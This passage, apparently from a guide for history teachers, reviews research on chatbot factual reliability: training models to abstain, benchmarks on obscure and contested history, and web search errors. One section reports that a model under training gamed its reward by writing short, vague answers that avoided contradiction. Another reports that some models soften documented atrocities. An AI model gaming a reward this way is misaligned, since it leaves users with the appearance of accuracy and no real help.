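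A penalty works well only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Chen and colleagues cite earlier attempts that produced models that abstained too often, even on easy questions, or gave less informative answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with a different reward. They took requests that people had sent to chatbots and had the model write several answers to each. Another model compared every answer with passages from relevant web pages. An answer scored 1 if nothing in it contradicted the passages and 0 if anything did. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scored the same as a correct answer.

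Training then made the rewarded answers more likely. With this reward alone, a model could do well by never answering, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. The easiest way for a model to earn the reward without changing much was to keep its correct answers and replace the wrong ones with an admission of ignorance.

Researchers tested Qwen3-8B before and after training on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Both times, they instructed it to say "I don't know" when unsure.

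| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| After training | 18 | 27 | 55 |

The model gave about two fewer correct answers per 100 and 44 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers made it answer every question, it got about as many right as before, so it hadn't lost the facts. Its average score on ten tests of other abilities, including mathematics and programming, hardly changed.

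The effect on longer answers was similar. The average biography shrank from 30 claims to about 14, but the number of correct claims stayed at nearly nine. The model mostly left out false claims, though more than a third of the remaining claims were still false.

The method needed careful tuning. When the penalty for changing was too weak, the model learned to avoid contradictions by writing very short answers that said little. Another version of the reward, based on the share of claims that sources supported, led the model to make vague, obviously true statements. Chen and colleagues tested only two small models, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to leading chatbots.

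Before training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 8% of the questions, even with the instruction "say so if you don't know." A teacher who adds this to a classroom chatbot's standing instructions therefore needs to test whether it works on the chosen model.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues tested chatbots with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. The chatbots made up less on questions about things that don't exist than on other questions.

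For art and research, they compared obscure real items with invented ones, using the same question templates for both. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented one. The models tended to decline to answer questions about the invented items and to make up details about the real ones.

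Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, which make it seem familiar and give a guess some chance of being right, while an invented item leaves none. This would fit Anthropic's finding that recognizing a name can switch off a model's default of declining to answer. It also complicates the argument about scoring, because a test without penalties doesn't penalize guesses about invented items either, so how familiar an item seems to the model must also matter.

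The experiment can't confirm the same contrast for history, because its history questions were all extremely obscure or invented, with no separate group of real items. One was about the municipal archivist of "Port-Lys" in 1564. Small models may also behave differently. The small model tested in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* made up answers to most questions with a false premise, including questions about things that don't exist.

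A common way to test a chatbot is to ask about a made-up book or treaty. Given these results, a chatbot that passes may still give false details about a minor real treaty. A better test includes obscure facts that the teacher can look up.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers may help, but not always. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

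### Which classroom questions are safe

A reasonable rule is to trust a leading model's memory for facts that many textbooks repeat and to look up everything else, though no study has drawn an exact line between safe and unsafe questions. How often a detail appears in print matters more than how famous the topic is, so the same topic can produce both safe and unsafe questions.

| Topic | Usually safe from memory | Needs a source |
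|---|---|---|
| French Revolution | The year the Bastille fell | What a minor deputy said in a particular debate |
| First World War | Which countries formed the Triple Entente | How many men from the students' town died |
| Jane Austen | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* | The exact wording and date of one of her letters |
| Russian Revolution | Which party seized power in 1917 | The page where a historian discusses a strike |

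"Usually safe" means that a rare error would do little harm, as in a quick revision question. If the answer is going into a worksheet for 200 students, someone should check even well-known facts, such as the year the Bastille fell.

Quotations and references always need a source, however famous the author. When Fan and colleagues asked models without search to support claims about research with citations, the reference was wrong or nonexistent for 28% of the claims by GPT-5.2, even with reasoning on, and for 39% of those by Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from late 2025. Events after a model's knowledge cutoff also need a source.

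In a long conversation, a chatbot can repeat its earlier mistakes because its previous answers are part of the input for each new reply. In the same test, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer, depending on the model, appeared again later in the conversation. If a student gets the same reference twice in one chat, the repetition doesn't confirm that the reference is correct.

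## Judging answers about history

Looking up a fact settles a question if the reference books agree. On history, they often disagree, and sometimes nobody recorded the fact.

Historians know more about the Global North than the Global South and more about recent periods than ancient ones, and they fill the gaps by inference. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Roman Empire's peak population, which scholars estimate at anywhere from 50 million to over 150 million. A chatbot that answers "about 60 million" hasn't necessarily made anything up, but a student may mistake the estimate for a count.

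Historians also disagree about causes, responsibility and credit, even for well-documented events. Russia honors Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while Italy honors Guglielmo Marconi. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same question, different history* that such disputes have no underlying correct answer, because which inventor a country credits depends more on the country than on what happened.

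Historians have to judge their sources as well as read them. In Sand's diary test, the entry about Saipan made sense only to someone who knew the girl had never been there. *Chronos* (2026), which introduces an AI assistant for historians, says that drawing knowledge from primary sources requires interpretation and expertise. It also argues that expert historians must judge the quality of historical research, because a single score can rarely capture it.

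### Facts and interpretations

"Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914" is a factual claim that anyone with an answer key can mark. "Germany was mainly responsible for the First World War" is an interpretation that some historians defend and others reject, so a grader shouldn't mark it simply right or wrong.

An interpretation can still contain errors. An answer about the causes of the war would deserve a low mark if it

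- relied on a false date or an invented quotation
- presented one side of a live debate as settled
- gave a discredited view the same standing as an accepted one
- left out evidence that any specialist would expect to see

Many statements fall in between. Whether a poorly documented kingdom had professional soldiers is a question of fact, but historians may have to infer the answer. A chatbot makes an error if it states that inference as though a document proved it.

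The answer key can also be biased toward one side. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how different language editions of Wikipedia describe three events in Romanian history, including the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940. Each edition has its own editors, who often draw on their own country's historians, so the articles differ in the facts they include and the authorities they rely on.

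Chatbots can show similar differences between languages. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found near-perfect agreement across languages on well-established points, such as the Holocaust in Romania. On a statement about the population of Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania have both claimed, the Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus. For topics like this, a teacher should take reference answers from historians in more than one country.

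### Lesser-known societies

HiST-LLM tests models on societies that school textbooks seldom cover. Hauser and colleagues built it from the Seshat Global History Databank, which has collected data on past societies since 2011. They turned about 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies into multiple-choice questions. Each question names a society, a period and a characteristic, such as writing. The four choices are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, so a correct answer must give both the fact and how firmly the evidence supports it.

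"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could get 47% right by choosing it every time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which measures accuracy separately for each of the four right answers and averages the results. A model that always chose "present" would score (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 25%, the same as guessing at random.

The best of the seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 46.0%, and the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, had 33.6%. When the researchers counted only "present" and "absent", the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, so trouble with the inferred answers explains only part of the low scores. GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on a standard multiple-choice test of high-school world history, so a high score on textbook history is weak evidence of how well a model knows less familiar societies.

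| Region | Balanced accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% |
| North America | 46.3% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% |
| East and Southeast Asia | 44.7% |
| Europe | 44.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% |
| Oceania | 38.0% |

Differences between periods were larger. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on the years from 8000 to 6000 BCE but 38.7% on those after 1500 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models answer well on the little that historians know about early societies but less well on later, more complex ones. Most of the data stops around 1850, so the result doesn't show that chatbots are weakest on the twentieth century.

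Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but they didn't give the test to any historians for comparison. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the entries. Research assistants had coded the rest under supervision, and the team expects review to change fewer than 5% of them. Most of the scholarship behind the entries is in English.

The researchers ran the test in August 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models. The Complexity Science Hub, the lead author's institute, said the team hoped to test models such as OpenAI's o3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, which collects results on the test, still lists only the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 survey, found that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. So the 46% result is a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

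The Stanford page also gives plain accuracy, which changes the ranking. Llama-3.1-70B comes first with 53.2%, only about six points more than a model would get by always choosing "present".

### A school-leaving exam

Students are more likely to ask a chatbot the kind of question found in school exams, which recent models answer very well. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers of the *Matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam. The papers contain 112 short-answer questions based on texts, maps, photographs and tables, and each paper ends with an essay of at least 600 words. Each model answered every question three times, in Polish, and wrote on all the essay topics. An experienced *Matura* examiner checked the marks.

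Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while Polish candidates averaged 44.1%. The weakest model, GPT-4o from 2024, scored about 86%. In every year, every model did at least as well as 94% of the candidates.

Six of the models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the top two models, so choosing a stronger model may largely solve the problem. A school would still need to test for the gap if its country's language has fewer speakers than Polish, or if less has been published about its country's history than about Poland's.

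Trzoss and colleagues read the answers that scored zero and found two recurring mistakes. One, which they call source decontextualization, is taking a source's content at face value without accounting for who wrote it, when or why. Question 7 of the 2024 paper gave two extracts from a chronicle and asked which described later events. Six models failed on all three attempts because they worked out the order by comparing the extracts' contents and ignored the author's context. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 avoided the mistake. The question did tell candidates to use information from both extracts, so comparing them was a reasonable start.

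The other mistake, temporal disorientation, means putting events in the wrong order or period. Question 22 of the 2025 paper quoted a treaty that created a military formation, and candidates had to decide whether a second source showed what later happened to that formation. Models often identified the right people or ideas but misplaced them in time, and on average they earned 42% of the marks. In another question, candidates had to pick the oldest of three documents, and several models recognized the documents but couldn't put them in order. Students would find these mistakes hard to notice because every name in the answer may be correct.

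Teachers can't assume that models struggle with the same questions as students. Many of the questions that Polish candidates found hardest, including one on the meaning of the saying "Paris is worth a mass", combined an image with a text. Models did best and most consistently on questions that combined the two.

Seven of the eight models got nearly full marks on the essays, but these marks are a poor measure of the quality of the argument. Some topics stated a thesis that candidates were supposed to reject or accept only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with the thesis in two thirds of its essays on these topics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one third. Essays that took the wrong position averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 averaged by those that took the right one.

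Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have written only nine of these essays, too few to rank the models. But the nearly identical marks show that a fluent essay can score well under an official marking scheme even when it reaches the wrong conclusion. A student who asks a chatbot to "explain why" something happened may get a persuasive defense of a false claim. Asking "Did wars with Turkey contribute most to Poland's decline?" is safer because it doesn't assume the answer.

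The exam papers and marking schemes are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. However, the models scored no higher on the 2023 paper, which had been online longest, than on the later ones. This is mild evidence that they weren't just repeating published answers.

### Is historical reasoning beyond current models?

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical abilities and reached the much less favorable conclusion that models excel at recognizing patterns but that historical reasoning is beyond even the leading ones. Scores fell sharply from leaked questions to unleaked ones, from Western history to global history, and from multiple-choice questions to open ones.

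These results are a good reason to distrust a high score on a multiple-choice test of Western history available online. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because tests can differ in difficulty for many other reasons. Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025, before the strongest models in the Polish study came out. Those models answered open questions almost perfectly, and the top two did about as well on Polish history as on world history. But the Polish exam was already public, so the study can't show how well the models would do on unleaked questions.

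In a newer test, *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took more care to avoid texts that models might have memorized. They wrote 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, and avoided authors whom people often quote online. To check for memorization, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. On questions of knowledge and inference, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100.

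Models did less well when they had to write as a person of the period would have. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, and the model has to answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves and pointed out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his memorandum on education. In 1882, a British colonial commission had credited Macaulay's advocacy, so a model that gave the commission's view would be answering from the wrong perspective.

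GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 on writing tasks of this kind, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The models tended to write caricatures, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. A chatbot that plays a Victorian factory owner in class is likely to have the same fault.

The scores are rising quickly, though. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 26.0. Models can also often recognize their own weak answers. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models these answers beside genuine passages, the models picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

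Leading models now mostly do well at the reasoning that school exams require, so Hutchinson's claim is too strong for that kind of work. They still sometimes misjudge a source or accept a thesis they should question. Neither the exam nor *Chronologic* tests a full research project, so they can't settle Humphries's claim that the newest systems can do a historian's work from start to finish. Harder tests of historical research exist, such as the one in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, which includes interpreting manuscripts and images.

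### Distorted and one-sided accounts

Students also ask about events that governments or political movements have deliberately misrepresented. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* covers 500 events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries in 45 countries and regions. It grades each answer against a scholarly account and a documented distortion of the same event.

The researchers used a language model to turn each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Five small and medium-sized models answered the resulting 5,500 prompts. Three other models graded the answers by majority vote. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that explicitly asked for the distorted version.

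| Answers that failed to match the scholarly account | Neutral request | Request for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When requests were neutral, only about 1% to 4% of the failed answers stated the distorted account as the truth. Most left out or softened the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. For example, an answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict".

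Some answers were made up. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union and contaminated villages in the Urals. One model was asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of that year, and it described a dam failure that never happened.

Failure rates also varied with the kind of text requested. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and among the lowest for fact checks and textbook passages. A teacher who needs background on a contested event would do better to ask for a fact check than for a speech.

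The high figures for explicit requests partly reflect models doing what the user asked. A teacher might want a distorted account for a lesson on propaganda. But in one type of prompt, the user asked for a post defending a country against "false accusations". A student who had heard only the official version could make that request sincerely, and the chatbot would probably help defend the distortion without correcting it.

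No professional historians helped write the accounts or judge the answers. Five people checked a sample of 30 answers, and the automatic verdicts matched their majority view 86.2% of the time. None of the tested models was among the strongest available, so leading chatbots may do better. Comparisons between countries are unreliable because 84% of the events come from seven countries. Iran has the highest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single event.

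Models seem to handle disputes over credit better. Guey and colleagues asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Of the 75,896 answers, 60.5% presented the credit as disputed, and 34.9% named a main inventor along with a rival or some sign of disagreement. Only 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact. But many of the questions named two rivals, which makes the dispute easy to acknowledge. A student who asks "Who invented the radio?" may get a single name more often.

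The language of the question also influenced which names appeared. Popov appeared in 85% of Russian-language answers about radio but in only about half of those in other languages. Marconi appeared in at least 98% of answers in every language. Students who ask only in English could miss a rival whom another country's textbooks treat as the inventor. Asking again in that country's language is a simple way to check for one.

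### Errors that models share

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions chosen because they tend to produce made-up answers. The researchers first tried 1,153 questions and kept the 327 that at least three models had answered with made-up information. They then wrote 500 more that targeted the same weaknesses. The models answered without search, and people graded the answers.

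Unlike Artificial Analysis, Alansari and Luqman calculate the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. They count confident false answers as hallucinations, but not wrong answers that express doubt or responses of "I don't know."

About 240 of the questions count as historical because they depend on people, events or facts from before 1999. One asks who said that the people dearest to him are those who point out his faults, a saying traditionally attributed to the caliph Omar bin Al-Khattab. Another asks what year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, although the two never performed together.

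| Factual hallucinations | All questions | Historical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Noon, a small Arabic model | 85.0% | 90.4% |

Fourteen of the 17 models did worse on the historical questions than on the whole set, but usually by only a few points. For GPT-5, the 95% interval for the historical questions runs from about 24% to 35%, so its four-point gap could be due to chance. Like other tests built from hard questions, this one doesn't show how often chatbots err in everyday use.

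Models often failed on the same questions. For each pair of models, Alansari and Luqman took the questions on which at least one hallucinated and calculated the share on which both did. For two Qwen models, this share was 69.8%, compared with about 43% if their errors had been independent. When one of the two hallucinated, the other also did more than four times in five.

GPT-5's overlap with most other models was lower, often below 35%, partly because it made fewer errors. The researchers also kept many questions because several models had failed them, which increased the overlap. Even so, a student shouldn't treat agreement between two chatbots as confirmation, especially if both use models from the same company.

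### Matching the check to the question

An answer key is enough to check a date, but judging an interpretation requires wider reading. *Lighthouse* (2026), which presents a chatbot for civil rights archives, predicts that history instructors will have students compare the chatbot's answers with the primary sources and historians' work. The table lists a suggested check for each type of question.

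| Type of question | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date or event | Wrong detail | Look it up in a reliable reference work |
| Estimate, such as an ancient population | One figure given as settled | Look for the range of estimates and the evidence behind them |
| Poorly documented society | Inference stated as documented fact | Find out from a specialist work whether the evidence is direct |
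| Order of events or documents | Right names in the wrong order or period | Date each item separately and make a timeline |
| Meaning of a source | Content taken at face value | Establish who wrote it, when and for whom, then reread the answer |
| Who said something | Saying attributed to the wrong person | Find the words in a published edition or the original document |
| Cause or significance | Agreement with the thesis in the question | Ask again without the thesis and compare historians who disagree |
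| Disputed credit or territory | One country's version only | Ask in another language and read historians from each country |
| Atrocity or official cover-up | Facts softened or left out, or false balance | List in advance the facts that an acceptable answer must include |
| Speaking as someone from the past | Caricature or the wrong point of view | Compare the answer with real texts by similar people |

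## Adding web search and other tools

Most of those checks begin with finding a source. A chatbot with web search can find sources itself, which usually improves its answers. But searching involves several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the answer wrong.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna searched PayPal's website once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an old article on the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

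### From the question to the citation

A model with search switched on decides whether to use it, and may answer from memory instead. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training, such as who currently holds an office. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and answered every question wrong when they didn't search. GPT-5 skipped the search on 23 questions, and these made up more than a quarter of its errors.

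In Kale's questions, only words such as "currently" showed that fresh information was needed. Walters and colleagues put the date in every prompt, and Luna searched every time. The two studies used different models, so the date may not be why Luna always searched, but adding it to a question takes little effort.

Next the model writes a query. If it is asked "Who led the strike?" in a conversation about Britain in 1926, it might search for "1926 strike leader" and get results about another country. The search engine then returns titles, web addresses and short extracts called snippets, and the model chooses which results to use. Kale sorted wrong answers by the step that had failed.

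| Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong after searching | Older facts | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor query | 60% | 44% |
| Poor, outdated or insufficient source | 23% | 40% |
| Good source, badly used | 17% | 16% |

Outdated pages are a bigger problem when a fact has changed recently, because the old answer stays on the web alongside the new one. A news item, *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, describes another test in which failed retrieval caused 38.8% of the errors and pages on the right topic but with the wrong details caused another 32.7%. A school can avoid some bad sources by limiting the search to a collection chosen in advance.

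On harder questions, models often base their searches on their own guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the source of each query in long searches for obscure facts. More than half of the queries started from something the model had generated itself rather than from information it had retrieved. If a model's first guess is that a certain writer wrote an anonymous pamphlet, it may spend its searches on that writer and never look for the pamphlet.

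Many models don't open the pages they find. Luna answered from snippets alone 53.6% of the time. Walters and colleagues also gave seven model setups the same ten search results for each fact. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

Models had the most trouble with athletes' clubs. For 72% of these facts, at least one snippet gave the new club, but for 70% at least one gave the old club, so the model often had to choose between them. Among the sports answers that open-weight models, which anyone can download, based on snippets, 20.2% were out of date.

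Part of the gap between snippets and pages may arise because weaker models read less. The smallest model in the comparison opened the fewest pages. A second experiment is better evidence that reading helps. When Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had to find a Wikipedia page itself, it accepted an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases, without opening a page in any of those 14. When the researchers put the same page into the prompt, it accepted the outdated claim in none of the 50 cases.

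A model can still give a wrong answer when its prompt contains the right page. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims under those conditions. To find out why, the researchers looked at its layers, the successive stages of calculation behind each word. They gave the model a list of facts that included the old club, followed by a page that named the new one. When the model answered wrongly, the new club typically scored higher than the old one partway through the layers, but lower near the end.

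Kale found that misused evidence was the least common problem, but when models in *LiveBrowseComp* found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. The difference probably comes from the questions. Kale's needed one or two searches, while those in *LiveBrowseComp* needed many, so models could overlook a useful passage among the rest.

Finally, the model attaches its citations. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. A student who opened the links would have caught most of the outdated answers.

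### Short questions with and without search

Kale also tested the four models on 783 questions about older facts, each tied to a date. The models could in principle have answered all of them from memory. Each model answered every question twice, once without search and once with up to two searches.

| Right answers | From memory | With search available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |
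| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |

The smaller models gained the most. GPT-5-mini with search did better than GPT-5 without it, so a school on a tight budget may get better results from a cheaper model with search than from a more expensive one without it.

Search also introduced some errors. Haiku 4.5 used search on 681 of the questions. Its answers went from wrong to right on 295 of them, went from right to wrong on 33, and stayed wrong on 143. That is about nine corrections for every new error, and some of the 33 may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

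The gain is larger for facts that changed after training. Walters and colleagues asked Luna to judge claims that were either current or out of date. When it gave a judgment, Luna was right 55.7% of the time from memory, little better than a coin toss, and 97.5% of the time with search.

Two older OpenAI models scored under 25% from memory on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1%, and that an older search model, GPT-4o Search Preview, reached 90%. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty, so even a perfect tool would score only about 97%. High SimpleQA scores with search therefore do little to distinguish current chatbots.

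Google's FACTS tests are harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them, including one for memory and one for search. The memory test has 2,104 questions that interest real users and have answers in Wikipedia. Each of five open-weight models got all of these questions wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which need several facts. For example, a question might ask where Yoko Ono's spouse was born instead of where John Lennon was born. All models use the same search engine.

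| Per 100 questions | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 |

The rest are abstentions. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure the effect of search. In the table, how well a model answers from memory is a poor guide to how well it answers with search. Opus 4.5 was far behind the other two from memory but gave the fewest wrong answers with search, partly because it abstained more often.

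Scores had risen only slightly by March 2026. That month, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on both tests, with 85.6% on the search test and 78.9% on the memory test.

### Long answers with citations

Answering a short question takes one fact, but an essay or a long explanation needs many, each with its own source. HalluHard, the main test by Fan and colleagues, measures how well models handle this in three-question conversations where they must support their factual claims with citations.

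| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, memory | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, memory | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 had reasoning switched on in both columns. In the first three rows, the rate is the share of checked claims that failed. The researchers took up to five claims from each answer, and another model looked up the sources. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support what the answer attributed to it, so a true statement with a bad citation counted as a hallucination. In coding, an answer failed if it contained any made-up package or function. The average therefore mixes claims with answers, and none of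 these figures is the share of false statements.

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose only for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on coding. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, given at most 1,500 legal claims and 600 coding answers for each setting. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, a wider spread than the difference search made. Still, search clearly didn't help there or with Opus 4.5's coding the way it did on research and medicine.

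For research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated bad references from unsupported content.

| Share of claims that failed | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still included something the cited source didn't support. Many research papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedia-style pages, which probably explains part of the gap between them. A history student who asks for journal articles may run into the same problem, with the chatbot citing real articles after reading only their abstracts.

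The content figures are less certain than the reference figures. On a sample of about 120 claims, the automatic checker agreed with people 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about content.

Both models have newer successors, and the test deliberately asks about specialized subjects, so the claims in students' chats should fail less often. Search probably still fixes missing sources more easily than misreported ones, because finding a title takes one search, while checking a claim means reading the source.

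### When the answer isn't online

Search can also lead a model away from a right answer. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on a fixed library of documents after removing every document that supported the correct answer, so searches could return only irrelevant or misleading pages. Given four attempts at each question, the models found the right answer to an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory, but only 6.2% when they used this search. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

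Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a model that can't confirm a guess might do better to withhold it. But it is a concern for questions about local history and unpublished documents, such as the one about Setsuko's diary, where related pages are easy to find but the right one may not exist.

The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same type, although the two tests took people about as much effort. On older tests, models can often guess the answer and use search to confirm it. A student won't get that advantage when asking about something that wasn't in the model's training data.

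Search may also worsen a model's answers to questions that don't need it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that switching search on cut the odds of a right answer by about two thirds on two tests, one of social bias and one of safety. These tests depend more on judgment than on looking things up, so the result doesn't contradict the gains on factual questions. It does suggest switching search off when students want help with a source they have already pasted in. The drop was larger through the developers' interface than in the ordinary chat window, which is another reason for a school to test the product its students will use.

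Models also become overconfident when they can search. Kale had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with how often the answers were right. For Sonnet 4.6, the average gap grew from 0.08 without search to 0.21 with it. A chatbot that has searched is more often right, but students can rely less on its stated confidence.

### Tools for historical sources

Some historical questions need more than web pages. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces HistBench, a test of 414 questions by more than 40 contributors, based on sources in 29 languages. One question gives three lines of Greek and asks which papyrus they come from. Another asks how many vehicles and men the Chinese commander Duo You captured in an attack on the Xianyun. The test includes 88 questions based on manuscripts and other handwriting, and 96 based on pictures. The researchers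 dropped questions that more than two models could solve without the source material.

They also built HistAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for this kind of work. A manager program splits up the question, sends each part to a suitable tool, checks the results and writes the answer.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Web browser | Searches, opens pages and finds archived versions of them |
| Literature search | Looks in Google Books, Google Scholar and the publisher Springer for exact passages |
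| Image search | Finds other places where a picture appears |
| Text recognition | Transcribes manuscripts and printed pages |
| Translation | Translates sources, including those in less common languages |
| File, audio and video tools | Extract text from documents and recordings, and still frames from video |

One question showed a portrait and asked for the man's name. The image search matched the portrait to Veit Rudolph Speckle. The literature search then confirmed that Speckle had engraved the illustrations for a sixteenth-century book on plants by Leonhart Fuchs. The question contained no name, title or date that a text search could have used.

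The 2026 version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o with ordinary web search answered 18.6% of the questions correctly. A general research system with a browser and a file reader, running on the same model, got 19.6%, and HistAgent got 28.5%. HistAgent's history tools and the way it combined them added about nine percentage points to the general system's score.

These results don't show which tool helped most, because the researchers compared whole systems and didn't remove the tools one at a time. Most of the gain might come from the transcription tool or from the literature search. A school or library that wants only one of them would have to test it separately.

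A stronger model can matter as much as better tools. OpenAI's o3, with ordinary search, got 32.4% in one attempt. The claim in the 2025 version of the paper that HistAgent matches or beats o3 depends on allowing HistAgent two attempts, which raised its score to 36.5%. HistAgent was clearly ahead on the easiest questions, with 28.9% to o3's 18.1%. All these models are now old, so the scores don't show how well a late-2026 chatbot would do.

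### Calculators and code for dates

History questions often involve small calculations, such as someone's age or the length of a war. To answer one FACTS question, a model has to identify three Olympic boxers, find their birth years and add them up to get 5,821. The addition is the easiest part to make reliable, because a calculator or a short program can do it.

To find the number of days from the fall of the Bastille to the execution of Louis XVI, a model with a code tool could write this in the programming language Python:

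`date(1793, 1, 21) - date(1789, 7, 14)`

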